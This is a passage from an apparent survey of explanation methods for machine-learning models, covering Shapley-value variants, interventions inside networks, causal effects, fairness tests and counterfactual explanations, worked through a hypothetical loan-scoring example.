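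In one test, x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.85 and the model's output was x₁. Marginal Shapley values correctly ranked x₁ first in all 500 cases. The restricted values ranked x₂ first in 4 percent of cases, and conditional values did so in more than 30 percent. A modified model added 5x₂ to the output, but only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9 percent of the data. For this model, marginal values ranked x₂ first in more than half the cases, and the restricted values did so in about 10 percent.

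They also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues, this time with harmless features correlated with race. Under the restricted values, race ranked first in most cases and a harmless feature never did. Under both marginal and conditional values, a harmless feature ranked first more often than race. But this test favoured the restricted method because the attack and the defence used the same region Z, and a real auditor wouldn't know where an attacker had drawn the boundary.

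A large Z gives results close to marginal sampling and leaves more room for manipulation, while a small Z excludes so many combinations that the results are less informative about the effects of interventions. When x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, only matching pairs are realistic, so f and g get the same values as with conditional sampling. If the copied feature is continuous, a random draw has no chance of matching exactly, and the restricted value isn't defined until the analyst widens Z to include pairs that nearly match.

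Unused features can also receive credit. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets 0 if Z is a box, meaning that each feature has its own separate range. But when features are correlated, a box includes many of the unrealistic combinations the method is supposed to exclude.

### Measuring the distance from the data

An analyst can also check how many altered inputs are unrealistic without changing the method. One way is to reuse the detector from the attacks, a classifier trained to distinguish real rows from altered ones. If it distinguishes them easily, the measured effects depend heavily on unfamiliar inputs. Xin and colleagues also recommend checking correlations between features, but their simulation shows that low correlations don't guarantee safety.

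A check of this kind can show that an estimated effect is unreliable, but it can't provide a better estimate. For f and g, it would reject half of the altered rows, and the analyst would learn only that the two features never vary separately in real cases.

### Training on the altered inputs

Another solution is to make the altered inputs familiar to the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an intervention valid only if training has prepared the model for the resulting inputs. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words, and the share of masked words varies during training from none to all. Texts with gaps are therefore familiar to the model, even though they are unnatural. To measure an input word's effect, they compare the scores the model gives to its output when the word is present and when it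 is masked.

This training also changes what the effects mean. Suppose a model learns to predict the outcome when x₁ = x₂ and either or both inputs may be masked. The model can predict perfectly from either input, so masking one has no effect, while masking both lowers the prediction to ½. It uses whatever input is available, so it differs from both f and g. Its outputs for masked inputs approach the conditional averages, which is why Frye and colleagues could train their substitute model in much the same way.

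The approach requires control over training, so an auditor can't apply it to an existing model without changing that model. It also covers only the interventions used in training, so a model trained on text with masked words may not be prepared for text in which one word replaces another.

On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of similarly sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The loss in performance is hard to isolate because Steerling-8B differs from those models in other ways, including an added layer of human-readable concepts.

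### Interventions inside a network

Researchers who study how neural networks work often intervene on internal activity instead of inputs. In activation patching, for example, they replace part of the activity at one layer with activity recorded from another input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such interventions can also put the model in internal states that it doesn't normally reach.

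Suppose the natural activity of two units always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first value from one point and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that replacing individual values can move activity outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common kinds of intervention on trained networks, and all three produced activity that differed measurably from the natural distribution.

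Such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activity by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. Or later layers might use only the sign of a value, so its size could change without affecting the output.

Harmful departures activate parts of the network that natural inputs do not. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns inputs to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit and never the third. To turn class B inputs into class A, they added the average difference between the two classes to the network's activity. For one of the two B inputs, the score rose from 0 to 0.5 and the answer changed to A, but the entire increase came from the third unit. The experiment seemed to confirm an account of how the network recognizes class A, even though it changed the answer through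 a pathway that no natural input activates.

An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered activity produced the expected answer in one range of contexts and an unrelated third class in another. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context.

Whether an input the model never sees is a problem depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Entering (1, 0) is a good way to find out whether a program reads x₁ or x₂, but it can't show which rule h applies to real cases.

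Grant and colleagues reduced the departures from natural activity by adding a penalty to the search for interventions. The penalty grows as the altered activity moves away from the average natural activity for the same values of the variables being studied. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activity closer to the natural distribution without making the interventions less accurate. In a simulated task, interventions found this way also worked better on classes not used in the search. But smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and the researchers have no general method for identifying the harmful ones.

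## Direct and total effects when features influence one another

Suppose a bank employee types different incomes into the refused applicant's form and leaves the savings entry at 25,000. The program's answer changes once the income passes 100,000. But if the applicant really earned more, they would also save more, because savings in this imaginary world are 30 percent of income plus a deposit of 2,500. The score would then be

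income + 5 × (0.3 × income + 2,500) = 2.5 × income + 12,500

This passes the threshold of 225,000 as soon as income passes 85,000.

| | Points per extra unit of income | Income needed for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Savings stay at 25,000 | 1 | more than 100,000 |
| Savings respond to income | 2.5 | more than 85,000 |

Of the 2.5 points, 1 comes from income itself and 1.5 from the extra savings (0.3 × 5).

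Many explanation methods assume causal independence of inputs, meaning that setting one feature never changes another. This is true of entries on a form, but Beckers notes that it "rarely holds" for the things the entries describe. He also proves that under this assumption, the question of what would have changed the decision always has the same answer whether the other features are held fixed or allowed to change in response.

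Either figure can mislead an applicant. Someone who hears that an income just above 85,000 would be enough might spend some of their savings, and the bank would then refuse the loan. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to list the features that nobody may interfere with. Here the explanation would be that a higher income is enough if the deposit stays at 2,500 and savings still depend on income as before.

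### Total, direct and controlled effects

Let x be the applicant's actual income, x′ a different income, and M(x) the savings that go with an income of x. If f(income, savings) is the output, four effects of changing x to x′ are:

- total effect: f(x′, M(x′)) − f(x, M(x))
- natural direct effect: f(x′, M(x)) − f(x, M(x))
- natural indirect effect: f(x, M(x′)) − f(x, M(x))
- controlled direct effect: f(x′, m) − f(x, m), where the analyst chooses the savings m

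"Natural" means that savings keep the value they actually had for this person. For a raise from 75,000 to 90,000, the first three effects are:

| | Income | Savings | Score | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual case | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | no |
| Total effect | 90,000 | 29,500 | 237,500 | yes |
| Natural direct effect | 90,000 | 25,000 | 215,000 | no |
| Natural indirect effect | 75,000 | 29,500 | 222,500 | no |

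The direct effect on the score is 15,000 and the indirect effect is 22,500, for a total of 37,500. For the decision, the direct and indirect effects are both 0 but the total effect is 1, because neither part of the change is enough to alter the decision on its own. Direct and indirect effects add up reliably only when the output is a sum of separate contributions, as the score is.

The controlled direct effect depends on the level the analyst chooses. If savings are set to 30,000, the same raise changes the decision from refusal to approval. If they are set to 50,000, the raise has no effect because the applicant gets the loan either way.

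Some features can't be held fixed while a related feature changes. Loftus and colleagues give the example of a country's population, GDP and GDP per capita. Any two of these determine the third, so changing one must change at least one of the others.

### Causal dependence plots

A causal dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature when the analyst decides, using a causal model, what happens to the others. For each row of the data and each value on the horizontal axis, the computer

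1. infers the row's background factors, such as the applicant's deposit,
2. sets the chosen feature to the value and recalculates the features downstream of it,
3. runs the prediction model on the result.

The average over all rows is the total dependence curve. For the refused applicant, an income of 90,000 goes into the model with savings of 29,500.

To plot the natural direct effect, we change the chosen feature and keep every downstream feature at its recorded value, so the altered row differs from the original only in the chosen feature. A partial dependence plot uses the same altered rows, so the two plots are identical under any causal model of the features.

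Direct and total curves can even slope in opposite directions. Loftus and colleagues simulated parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S:

- F := 2P³ + noise
- S := F − P² + noise

If P rises from 0 to 1.5 while funding stays the same, salary falls by 2.25. If funding responds to P, funding rises by 6.75 and salary rises by 4.5. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict salary. Its partial dependence plot showed only a weak relationship with parental income, while its total dependence curve rose clearly. The forest had learned a direct dependence that sloped upward, although the true direct effect is negative. The partial dependence plot described the forest correctly, but anyone who took it as a description of salaries would have got the direction of the direct effect wrong.

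They found a similar reversal in measurements of proteins in human cells. A neural network predicted the level of one protein from the levels of others, including one called PKA. As PKA increased, the prediction fell if the other proteins were held fixed, but rose if the proteins downstream of PKA were allowed to respond. A SHAP plot showed only the fall, which could mislead a biologist planning to raise PKA in an experiment.

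Loftus and colleagues show in simulations that a wrong causal model can produce a misleading total curve. To plot one feature's curve, however, the analyst only needs to know how that feature affects the features downstream of it. If several causal models are plausible, the analyst can plot the range of curves they produce. In an earlier version of their paper, an algorithm that infers causal graphs from data could not determine whether the size of tumour cells influences their shape or the reverse, so Loftus and colleagues examined both possibilities.

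### Effects on the prediction and on the outcome

People who ask how much a feature matters may have any of three questions in mind.

| Question | What changes | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| How does an entry affect the prediction? | One entry on the form | Access to the program |
| How does a real feature affect the prediction? | The feature and everything downstream of it | Access to the program and a causal model of the features |
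| How does a real feature affect the real outcome? | The feature and everything downstream of it | An experiment, or causal assumptions that include the outcome |

Income has an effect of 1 point per unit in the first row and 2.5 points per unit in the second. The safety deposit box example shows how the second and third rows differ, because renting a box would change the prediction of a program that had learned to associate boxes with loans but would not change the bank's own decision.

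A partial dependence plot normally answers the first question. It can also answer the third if the model is accurate and meets Zhao and Hastie's back-door condition, which requires that the plotted feature affect no other input and that no confounding remain.

Suppose one program predicts the bank's score from income and savings, and another predicts it from income and the initial deposit. Both predict every applicant's score correctly, since income and deposit together determine savings. The first program violates the condition because income affects savings, and its partial dependence curve for income has a slope of 1. The second meets the condition if income and deposits have no hidden common cause with the score, and its curve has a slope of 2.5, which is the true total effect of income on the score. Because the two programs are equally accurate, an analyst can't use accuracy to decide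 which plot to trust.

### Shapley values that use a causal graph

The Shapley value of a feature depends on v(S), the average output when the features in a set S have their actual values. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define it as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues applied the same expression to entries in a program, so the other entries stayed as they were and the result was marginal sampling. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real features, so changing S also affects anything downstream of it.

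To compare the methods on the loan score, suppose the average applicant earns 65,000 and deposited 2,500. Average savings are then 22,000 and the average score is 175,000. The refused applicant's score of 200,000 is 25,000 higher, and the methods divide this difference as follows.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Causal Shapley values, all orders | 17,500 | 7,500 |
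| Causal Shapley values, causes before effects | 25,000 | 0 |

Setting income first raises the average score by 25,000, of which 10,000 is direct and 15,000 comes through savings. If savings are set first, income adds only its direct 10,000. Averaging the two gives income 17,500. If only the orders in which causes come before their effects are used, income gets all the credit, because this applicant's deposit is average and the above-average savings are entirely due to income.

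Heskes and colleagues think that either choice of orders can be appropriate, but the restricted one can, oddly, give different values for the same data and network. If a network computes the XOR of two independent inputs and returns 1, each input gets ¼. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes the restricted values to 0 and ½.

Their method also distinguishes causes from mere correlates. If a program predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, season still gets credit because it influences temperature. If the program used season alone, temperature would get no credit, because changing the temperature doesn't change the season. Conditional sampling would give credit to the unused feature in both cases. The analyst has to supply at least a partial causal order of the features and say which correlations come from hidden common causes.

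#### Attributing the real outcome

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the prediction f(X) with the real outcome Y and calls the results do-Shapley values. In its example, a video streaming company wants to know how discounts, sales calls and software bugs contribute to keeping customers. No program produces this outcome, so the company can't rerun one with new values. It has to estimate every v(S) from its records, using a causal graph that also shows where hidden common causes may exist.

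Records don't always determine these effects. Jung and colleagues prove that they do if no chain of hidden common causes connects a feature to anything it directly influences. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, show that if the records determine the effects of setting each feature on its own, they also determine the effects of setting any group of features.

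Witter and colleagues also reduce the computation by finding interventions that must have the same effect. In the loan example, setting the deposit makes no difference once savings are set, so only six of the eight possible sets of income, deposit and savings need separate calculations. With more features, the reduction can be much larger, depending on the graph.

In a simulation, Jung and colleagues generated the outcome as 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ plus noise and compared estimated rankings of the features with the ranking by true do-Shapley values. Across three causal graphs, the rank correlation was between 0.8 and 1 for their best estimator, and between −0.74 and 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. This shows that the estimator works when the graph is known. Because the true do-Shapley values served as the correct answer, the simulation doesn't test whether they are the right measure.

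#### Intervening on single arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that setting a feature gives it credit for what it inherited from its causes. In the table above, savings get 7,500 when all orders count, even though the applicant's deposit is only average. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on the arrows of the causal graph one at a time. For example, it can pass the applicant's actual income to the savings equation while the score still uses an income drawn from the population.

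The loan example has three arrows. Setting the arrow from income to savings adds 15,000 to the average score, and setting the arrow from income to the score adds 10,000. The arrow from savings to the score adds nothing, because average savings have already reached 25,000. A feature's value is the sum of what its outgoing arrows add, so income gets 25,000 and savings get 0. This matches the version that sets causes before effects, but the two can differ when features interact. DAG-SHAP can set savings before the direct arrow from income to the score, so income can also get credit for what it adds in combination with the applicant's actual savings.

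The method requires a complete causal graph without cycles and a model of how each feature depends on its causes. On simulated data, its average error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal Shapley values, the next best method. On census data, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal Shapley values. But Sun and colleagues built the benchmark themselves by making a separate copy of a cause for each of its arrows and attributing the output to the copies. A method that gives credit to arrows should do well on this test, so the errors don't show which way of dividing credit is best.

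#### Intervening only on the context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, begin with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

glucose := 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. Suppose the reading is 129. After 10 grams of carbohydrates, a healthy patient would be expected to have a reading of 89, so 129 suggests diabetes. After 110 grams, 129 is normal. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to be diabetic, and conditional Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective. This is called collider bias. It arises when an analyst holds fixed a common effect of two variables, here the glucose reading.

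Martin and Haufe avoid it by observing the feature under study and intervening on the others. In place of the usual change in v, they use

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Setting the glucose reading from outside breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get a cc-Shapley value of 0. Glucose still gets a nonzero value because observing it gives information about diabetes. Causal and do-Shapley values would give both features 0, since neither causes diabetes. The cc-Shapley value therefore measures what we learn about the outcome by observing a feature, and a doctor shouldn't read it as the effect of changing the feature.

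In a second simulation, patients with a high body-mass index had diabetes more often, but the conditional Shapley values for a high index were negative, which made it look like evidence against diabetes. The cc-Shapley values had the correct sign. On the same protein data that Loftus and colleagues used, the cc-Shapley values also agreed better with each protein's individual relationship to the target. The method requires the causal graph and assumes no hidden common causes. It also trains two models for each feature and each set of other features, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features.

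### Estimating effects on the outcome without a graph

One recent method doesn't ask the user for a causal graph. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, trained a neural network on artificial tables of data. They generated each table from a structural causal model, so they knew the true effect of every feature and could train the network to predict these effects from the table alone. A user then enters a real table and gets an estimate for every feature at once. The quantity it estimates is

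E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

divided by the standard deviation of Y. Features are rescaled first, so this is the effect of moving a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

FADO's estimates were compared with SHAP values for a conventional prediction model in several small causal structures. When X₁ affects Y only through X₂, SHAP gives X₁ little importance because the model can rely on X₂, but FADO detects the effect. When Y causes X₁, as a disease causes a symptom, SHAP gives X₁ high importance because it helps to predict Y, while FADO's estimate is close to 0 because changing X₁ wouldn't change Y.

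On new artificial tables, the correlation between FADO's estimated effects and the true effects ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, depending on the type of causal model. An estimate based only on each feature's correlation with Y scored between 0.60 and 0.86. FADO did worst on one of the types with hidden common causes. The test tables came from the same types of causal model as the training tables, so these results don't show how well FADO would do on data generated in other ways.

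FADO still makes causal assumptions, which are now built into its artificial training data. Sometimes two causal models produce exactly the same data. If X and Y are normally distributed and linearly related, for instance, the data can't show which one causes the other. Suppose X has an effect of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, and the training data make the two equally likely. Flaxman and colleagues show that the best possible estimate under their training method is the average, 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. More data of the same kind would not help. They present FADO as a way to rank features by their effects, not to estimate the effect of a particular treatment precisely.

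### Changing a protected attribute

A common test for discrimination is to change a person's gender or race in the input and see whether the decision changes. If a program never receives gender, there is no entry to change, so gender's direct effect is 0 for everyone, though its total effect may still be large.

Suppose employers pay women 10,000 less than men for the same work, and a woman with a deposit of 2,500 earns 78,000. Her score is 2.5 × 78,000 + 12,500 = 207,500, and the lender refuses the loan. With a man's pay of 88,000, her score would have been 232,500, which is enough to get the loan. Loftus and colleagues point out that a causal dependence plot can show this effect of gender if the analyst includes gender in the causal model, even though the program doesn't use it. Unlike conditional Shapley values, the plot wouldn't credit shoe size, because changing people's shoe size doesn't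 affect their pay.

The total effect doesn't show who is responsible. In this example, the employers discriminate, and the lender passes the disadvantage on by using income. Some definitions of fairness require that a protected attribute have no total effect on the decision, while others count only effects along pathways that someone has judged unfair. A regulator might accept a disparity that arises through income but not through postcodes. Loftus and colleagues note that an auditor may have a legal duty to make particular causal assumptions.

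A flip test can also miss discrimination when the attribute's effects cancel out. Beckers imagines two interviewers, one who rejects every religious applicant and one who rejects every non-religious applicant. Nobody gets the job, so changing an applicant's religion never changes the result, although religion is the reason for every rejection.

A more basic objection is that social categories can't be changed in isolation. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that a diagram with an arrow from sex to income wrongly treats sex as a separate cause of social facts. In their view, many of these facts are part of what it means to belong to a sex in a given society. Gender and social position would then be related more by definition, like GDP and GDP per capita, than by cause, like income and savings. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argued in 2021 that social categories often may not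 allow the manipulation required by counterfactuals that change them, so it may be impossible to say whether those counterfactuals are true.

One reply is that a test can change what a decision-maker sees instead of changing the person. Researchers send employers identical CVs under different names, and an auditor can change the gender entry on a form. The auditor doesn't need a theory of gender to find out whether a program responds to that entry, but this kind of test measures only the direct effect.

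For the total effect, an analyst can ask about a specific practice. The loan calculation changed only what employers pay, and the question "What would the lender have decided if employers had paid her the same as men?" has a definite answer in the model. Choosing this practice over other differences between men's and women's lives requires a view about what counts as discrimination, which neither the program nor the causal graph can supply. An auditor who reports a total effect of gender should therefore name the practices that the calculation changes and explain why they are unfair.

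## The counterfactual flip and what it establishes

If someone changes the refused applicant's savings entry from 25,000 to 30,001 and leaves income at 75,000, the score rises from 200,000 to 225,005 and the program grants the loan. This is a flip, a change to the input that changes the model's decision. A flip may alter one feature or many. Researchers use the term "counterfactual explanation" for an explanation that reports a flip.

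Counterfactual flips avoid some of the choices that complicate feature effects. A flip involves only one case and uses the altered input as the reference, so researchers don't have to choose a background distribution. They also don't have to divide credit among features. But people can easily infer more from a flip than it establishes.

### Flips as explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations explain automated decisions with counterfactuals. In its example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

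Wachter and colleagues argued that people may want an explanation to understand a decision, challenge it or get a better one next time, and that none of these aims requires knowing how the program works. A neural network can contain millions of interacting variables that no layperson could follow, and its owner may want to keep it secret. A flip describes only how the decision depends on facts about the person. Wachter and colleagues draw on the idea from the philosophy of knowledge that a fact helps to explain why someone holds a belief if they would not have held it had the fact been different.

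European law now gives the idea some support. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's data protection regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, but in 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does contain one. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but that the Austrian court could accept information on how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

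To find a flip, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the actual input x and the altered one. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. If λ is small, the output at the minimum can be far from y′. For example, if f(x) = x, x = 0, y′ = 1 and the distance is |x′|, the minimum is at x′ = 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.95 for λ = 10 and 0.995 for λ = 100. The method therefore raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, because a search can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

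Later methods use other distances and add requirements, for instance that a person could actually make the change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) classifies the possible types of counterfactual explanation and finds that nearly all existing methods belong to one family, which explains individual decisions rather than a model's behaviour as a whole.

### The but-for test and actual causes

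A flip resembles the but-for test used in law, by which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test gives the wrong answer in some well-known cases, such as when a second cause stands ready to produce the same outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, therefore uses a broader definition, which revises one that Halpern and Pearl first published in 2001. The facts X = x are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

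1. X = x is true and the outcome occurred.
2. There are other values x′ such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and certain other variables, W, had kept their actual values.
3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant facts from a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

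Beckers calls the facts held fixed in condition 2 the witness, while Halpern's use of the word also covers the new values x′. The example of the two biased interviewers, who between them reject everyone, shows why a witness can be needed. A religious applicant would still be rejected if they were non-religious, so religion fails the but-for test. But the interviewer who rejects non-religious people did not reject this applicant. If we hold that fact fixed and make the applicant non-religious, neither interviewer objects and the applicant gets the job. Religion is therefore an actual cause of the rejection, with that interviewer's verdict as the witness.

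Halpern doubts that anyone could prove that a definition of causation is the right one. The case for this definition is that it gives sensible answers in the standard examples.

### Why independent inputs need no witness

The definition is much simpler for a program's inputs. Chockler and Halpern (2024) prove in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that the witness is unnecessary when variables are causally independent. For example, changing the savings entry on a form leaves income at 75,000, so also holding income at 75,000 makes no difference. The same is true of any other input, so condition 2 requires only that the change to X alter the decision. With condition 3, the definition picks out minimal flips, which alter the decision and contain no unnecessary change.

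Beckers proves that when inputs are independent, it makes no difference whether the other features stay fixed or respond to the change. The theorem also covers the intermediate case, where some features, called the witness, keep their actual values and the rest respond.

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) defend treating the input features of images as causally independent, but accept that this is only an approximation for tabular data. That limitation applies more to the attributes of the people a table describes than to the entries in the table.

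The simplification also requires that the causal model contain only the inputs and the output. A program might receive an applicant's religion as its only input and compute both interviewers' verdicts internally. If changing the religion never changes the output, there is no flip. But if the causal model also includes the two verdicts, religion is an actual cause again.

### Four claims that a flip might support

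Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, "With savings of 30,001 you would have got the loan." The applicant might draw any of four conclusions from a statement like this:

- The stated change would have altered the decision.
- Every feature in the stated change was a cause of the refusal.
- Features that the statement leaves out were not causes.
- The same change would work for similar applicants.

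If the program is deterministic, we know the change would have altered the decision, because someone entered the new values, ran the program and saw a different output. The result applies to the program as it was that day and to the entries on the form. It doesn't show what would happen if the applicant's real income rose and their savings changed as a result.

### Whether every changed feature is a cause

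Suppose the program also receives an entry for the safety deposit box but ignores it. Raising savings to 30,001 and entering a box flips the output, although the box contributes nothing. So a flip shows only that the changed features together made a difference. Beckers proves more generally that every counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause, so at least some of the changed features were causes, but not necessarily all. Beckers's definition of an actual cause differs from Halpern's and is based on sets of facts that guarantee the outcome.

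Minimality closes this gap, and an exact search for the nearest flip provides one kind of minimality. If part of a change were enough to flip the decision, that part alone would be a closer flip, at least under any distance that grows with each added change. So dropping any change from the nearest flip, while keeping the others as they are, would undo the flip.

This leaves open which alternatives count. The refused applicant's score has to rise by just over 25,000 points, and each unit of savings adds five times as many points as a unit of income. In straight-line distance, the shortest way to the boundary changes income and savings in proportion to their weights, 1 to 5. Raising income by t and savings by 5t raises the score by t + 25t = 26t, so t must be about 962. The nearest flip therefore raises income by about 962 and savings by about 4,808.

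| Income | Savings | Score | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,962 | 29,808 | 225,002 | yes |
| 75,962 | 25,000 | 200,962 | no |
| 75,000 | 29,808 | 224,040 | no |
| 75,000 | 30,001 | 225,005 | yes |

The first three rows show that both changes are necessary if we keep the new values. Raising income to 75,962 alone isn't enough, and neither is raising savings to 29,808 alone. But the last row shows that a slightly larger increase in savings is enough by itself. The pair is therefore minimal only if a change to one feature has to use the same new value.

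Published definitions differ on this point. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of facts is not a cause if a smaller part of it meets the conditions, even with different new values. Income and savings are then separate causes of the refusal, since changing either alone could have changed the decision, but the pair is not a cause. Chockler and Halpern test the smaller part only with the new values it had in the full set, so the pair also counts as a cause.

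The difference can determine whether a feature counts as a cause. Suppose the lender adds 1,000 points for long-standing customers, and our applicant isn't one. Changing this entry alone would not get the applicant a loan. Changing it and raising savings to 29,900 would, because the score would be 200,000 + 24,500 + 1,000 = 225,500, and neither change would be enough without the other. So if the new values are kept, not being a long-standing customer is part of a cause of the refusal. It is not part of any cause if other values are allowed, because a larger increase in savings or income makes the customer change unnecessary in every combination. That seems the worse answer, since the feature is worth 1,000 points. The two versions always agree when all features are yes-or-no, because each feature has only one other value.

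Beckers avoids the ambiguity by naming the alternative in the claim: the refusal depends on the applicant having 75,000 and 25,000 rather than 75,962 and 29,808. A claim in this form can be checked without first deciding which alternatives count, as can an effect reported with its reference value.

### Unchanged features and similar cases

A counterfactual flip that doesn't change a feature isn't evidence that the feature was irrelevant. For example, the lender's statement about savings doesn't mention income, but an income of 100,001 would also have secured the loan.

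Wachter and colleagues give this warning themselves. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For five students, they then looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would give an average prediction. Only the exam score changed for the three white students, but for the two Black students, race also changed to white. For one of the Black students, the exam score rose from 28 to 33.5. Someone who saw only the white students' explanations might conclude that the network ignored race.

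This limits what a lender can achieve under the European judgment. The Court accepts information about changes that would have led to a different result, but it also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used. A single flip may provide that information but largely fail to show people which data was used.

A flip also doesn't show that the same change would work for other people. Under the loan rule, raising savings by 5,001 adds 25,005 points for every applicant, so everyone whose score was above 199,995 would get a loan. But we know this from the rule, not from the flip. With XOR, a change that raises the output in one case lowers it in another. Applying a result to other inputs requires a structural model, as Joshi and colleagues note for language models.

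Even for the same person, a larger change in the same direction may not work. An applicant told that savings of 30,001 are enough will assume that 40,000 would be too. That is true of the loan rule, but a flexible model might have learned to refuse people whose savings are unusually high for their income.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers can make an image classifier give a completely different label by changing the pixels so slightly that people don't notice. Such an adversarial example is also a flip, often one very close to the original image. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this, calling one standard form of it "a counterfactual by a different name". If the nearest flip is a pattern of noise that people can't see, it's hard to see how it could explain why the classifier labeled the image a dog.

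A simple calculation shows how such flips arise. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, each pixel has a weight of +1 or −1, and the score must rise by 50 to change the label. Changing every pixel by 0.005 in the right direction is enough, since 10,000 × 0.005 = 50, and this change is invisible. Changing 50 pixels by 1 is also enough, but that change is visible. The straight-line distance from the original image is 0.5 for the invisible change and about 7.1 for the visible one, so a search for the nearest flip finds the invisible one.

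Wachter and colleagues reply that the standard work on adversarial examples uses unsuitable distances, which favour many small changes over a few large ones. They prefer to measure distance by adding up the sizes of the changes. In the example, both totals are 50. If some pixels had larger weights than others, changing only those pixels would give the smallest total.

They also observe that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images. They think a useful flip has to be possible as well as close to the original input. They concede that researchers need a better way to describe what real images look like before flips can reliably explain image classifiers. Unrealistic inputs cause the same difficulty for feature effects.

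The formal definition of an actual cause doesn't solve the problem. If the 10,000 small changes are only just enough to flip the label, each is necessary given the others. So under the version of the definition that keeps the new values, the original pixel values together are an actual cause of the label. This is true of the program, and useful to an engineer worried about attacks. But a set of facts can meet the definition without helping someone who wants to know what the classifier recognised.

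### Choosing among many flips

The loan rule has infinitely many flips, because any combination of changes that adds more than 25,000 points flips the decision. The distance measure determines which one the applicant hears about. The third row of the table below divides each change by a typical spread for that feature among applicants, here 20,000 for income and 2,000 for savings.

| Distance | Nearest flip |
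|---|---|
| Straight line | Income up by 962 and savings by 4,808 |
| Sum of the changes | Savings up by just over 5,000 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its spread | Income up by just over 25,000 |

Wachter and colleagues recommend the last distance as a first choice. They measure a feature's spread by its median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of its values from their median. With these numbers, the savings flip has a distance of 5,000/2,000 = 2.5 and the income flip has a distance of 25,000/20,000 = 1.25.

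Some distance measures are clearly bad. When Wachter and colleagues used straight-line distance without scaling for the law students, the search returned an earlier grade average of 5.3 for one student and −1.6 for another. Grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even absurd changes to them counted as small. But there are usually several reasonable distance measures, and they can lead to different counterfactuals.

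Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the choice depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that the distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. Dividing by the spread relies on this assumption, but the spread of incomes among applicants is weak evidence of how hard it would be for this applicant to earn 25,000 more. Another assumption is that features matter only for the decision in question, but a second job might secure the loan and also leave a parent with no time for their children. Two others are that a change in a feature's value corresponds to something a person can do, and that the model stays the same over time.

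Ranking flips by distance therefore involves judging which changes are reasonable to expect of someone. The applicant may disagree with that judgement but never learns that anyone made it. Barocas and colleagues conclude that these explanations give decision-makers unchecked power.

They also see a paradox in explanations that are meant to respect people's autonomy. To recommend a change that suits an applicant, a lender would need to know a great deal about the applicant's life, which many people would find intrusive.

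Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, describes how a dishonest bank could use this power to build a distance measure that always places flips involving race further away than any others. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even if changing it would have reversed the decision, and every explanation the bank gave would still be true. Some well-intentioned methods also leave out race, because they report only changes that a person could make.

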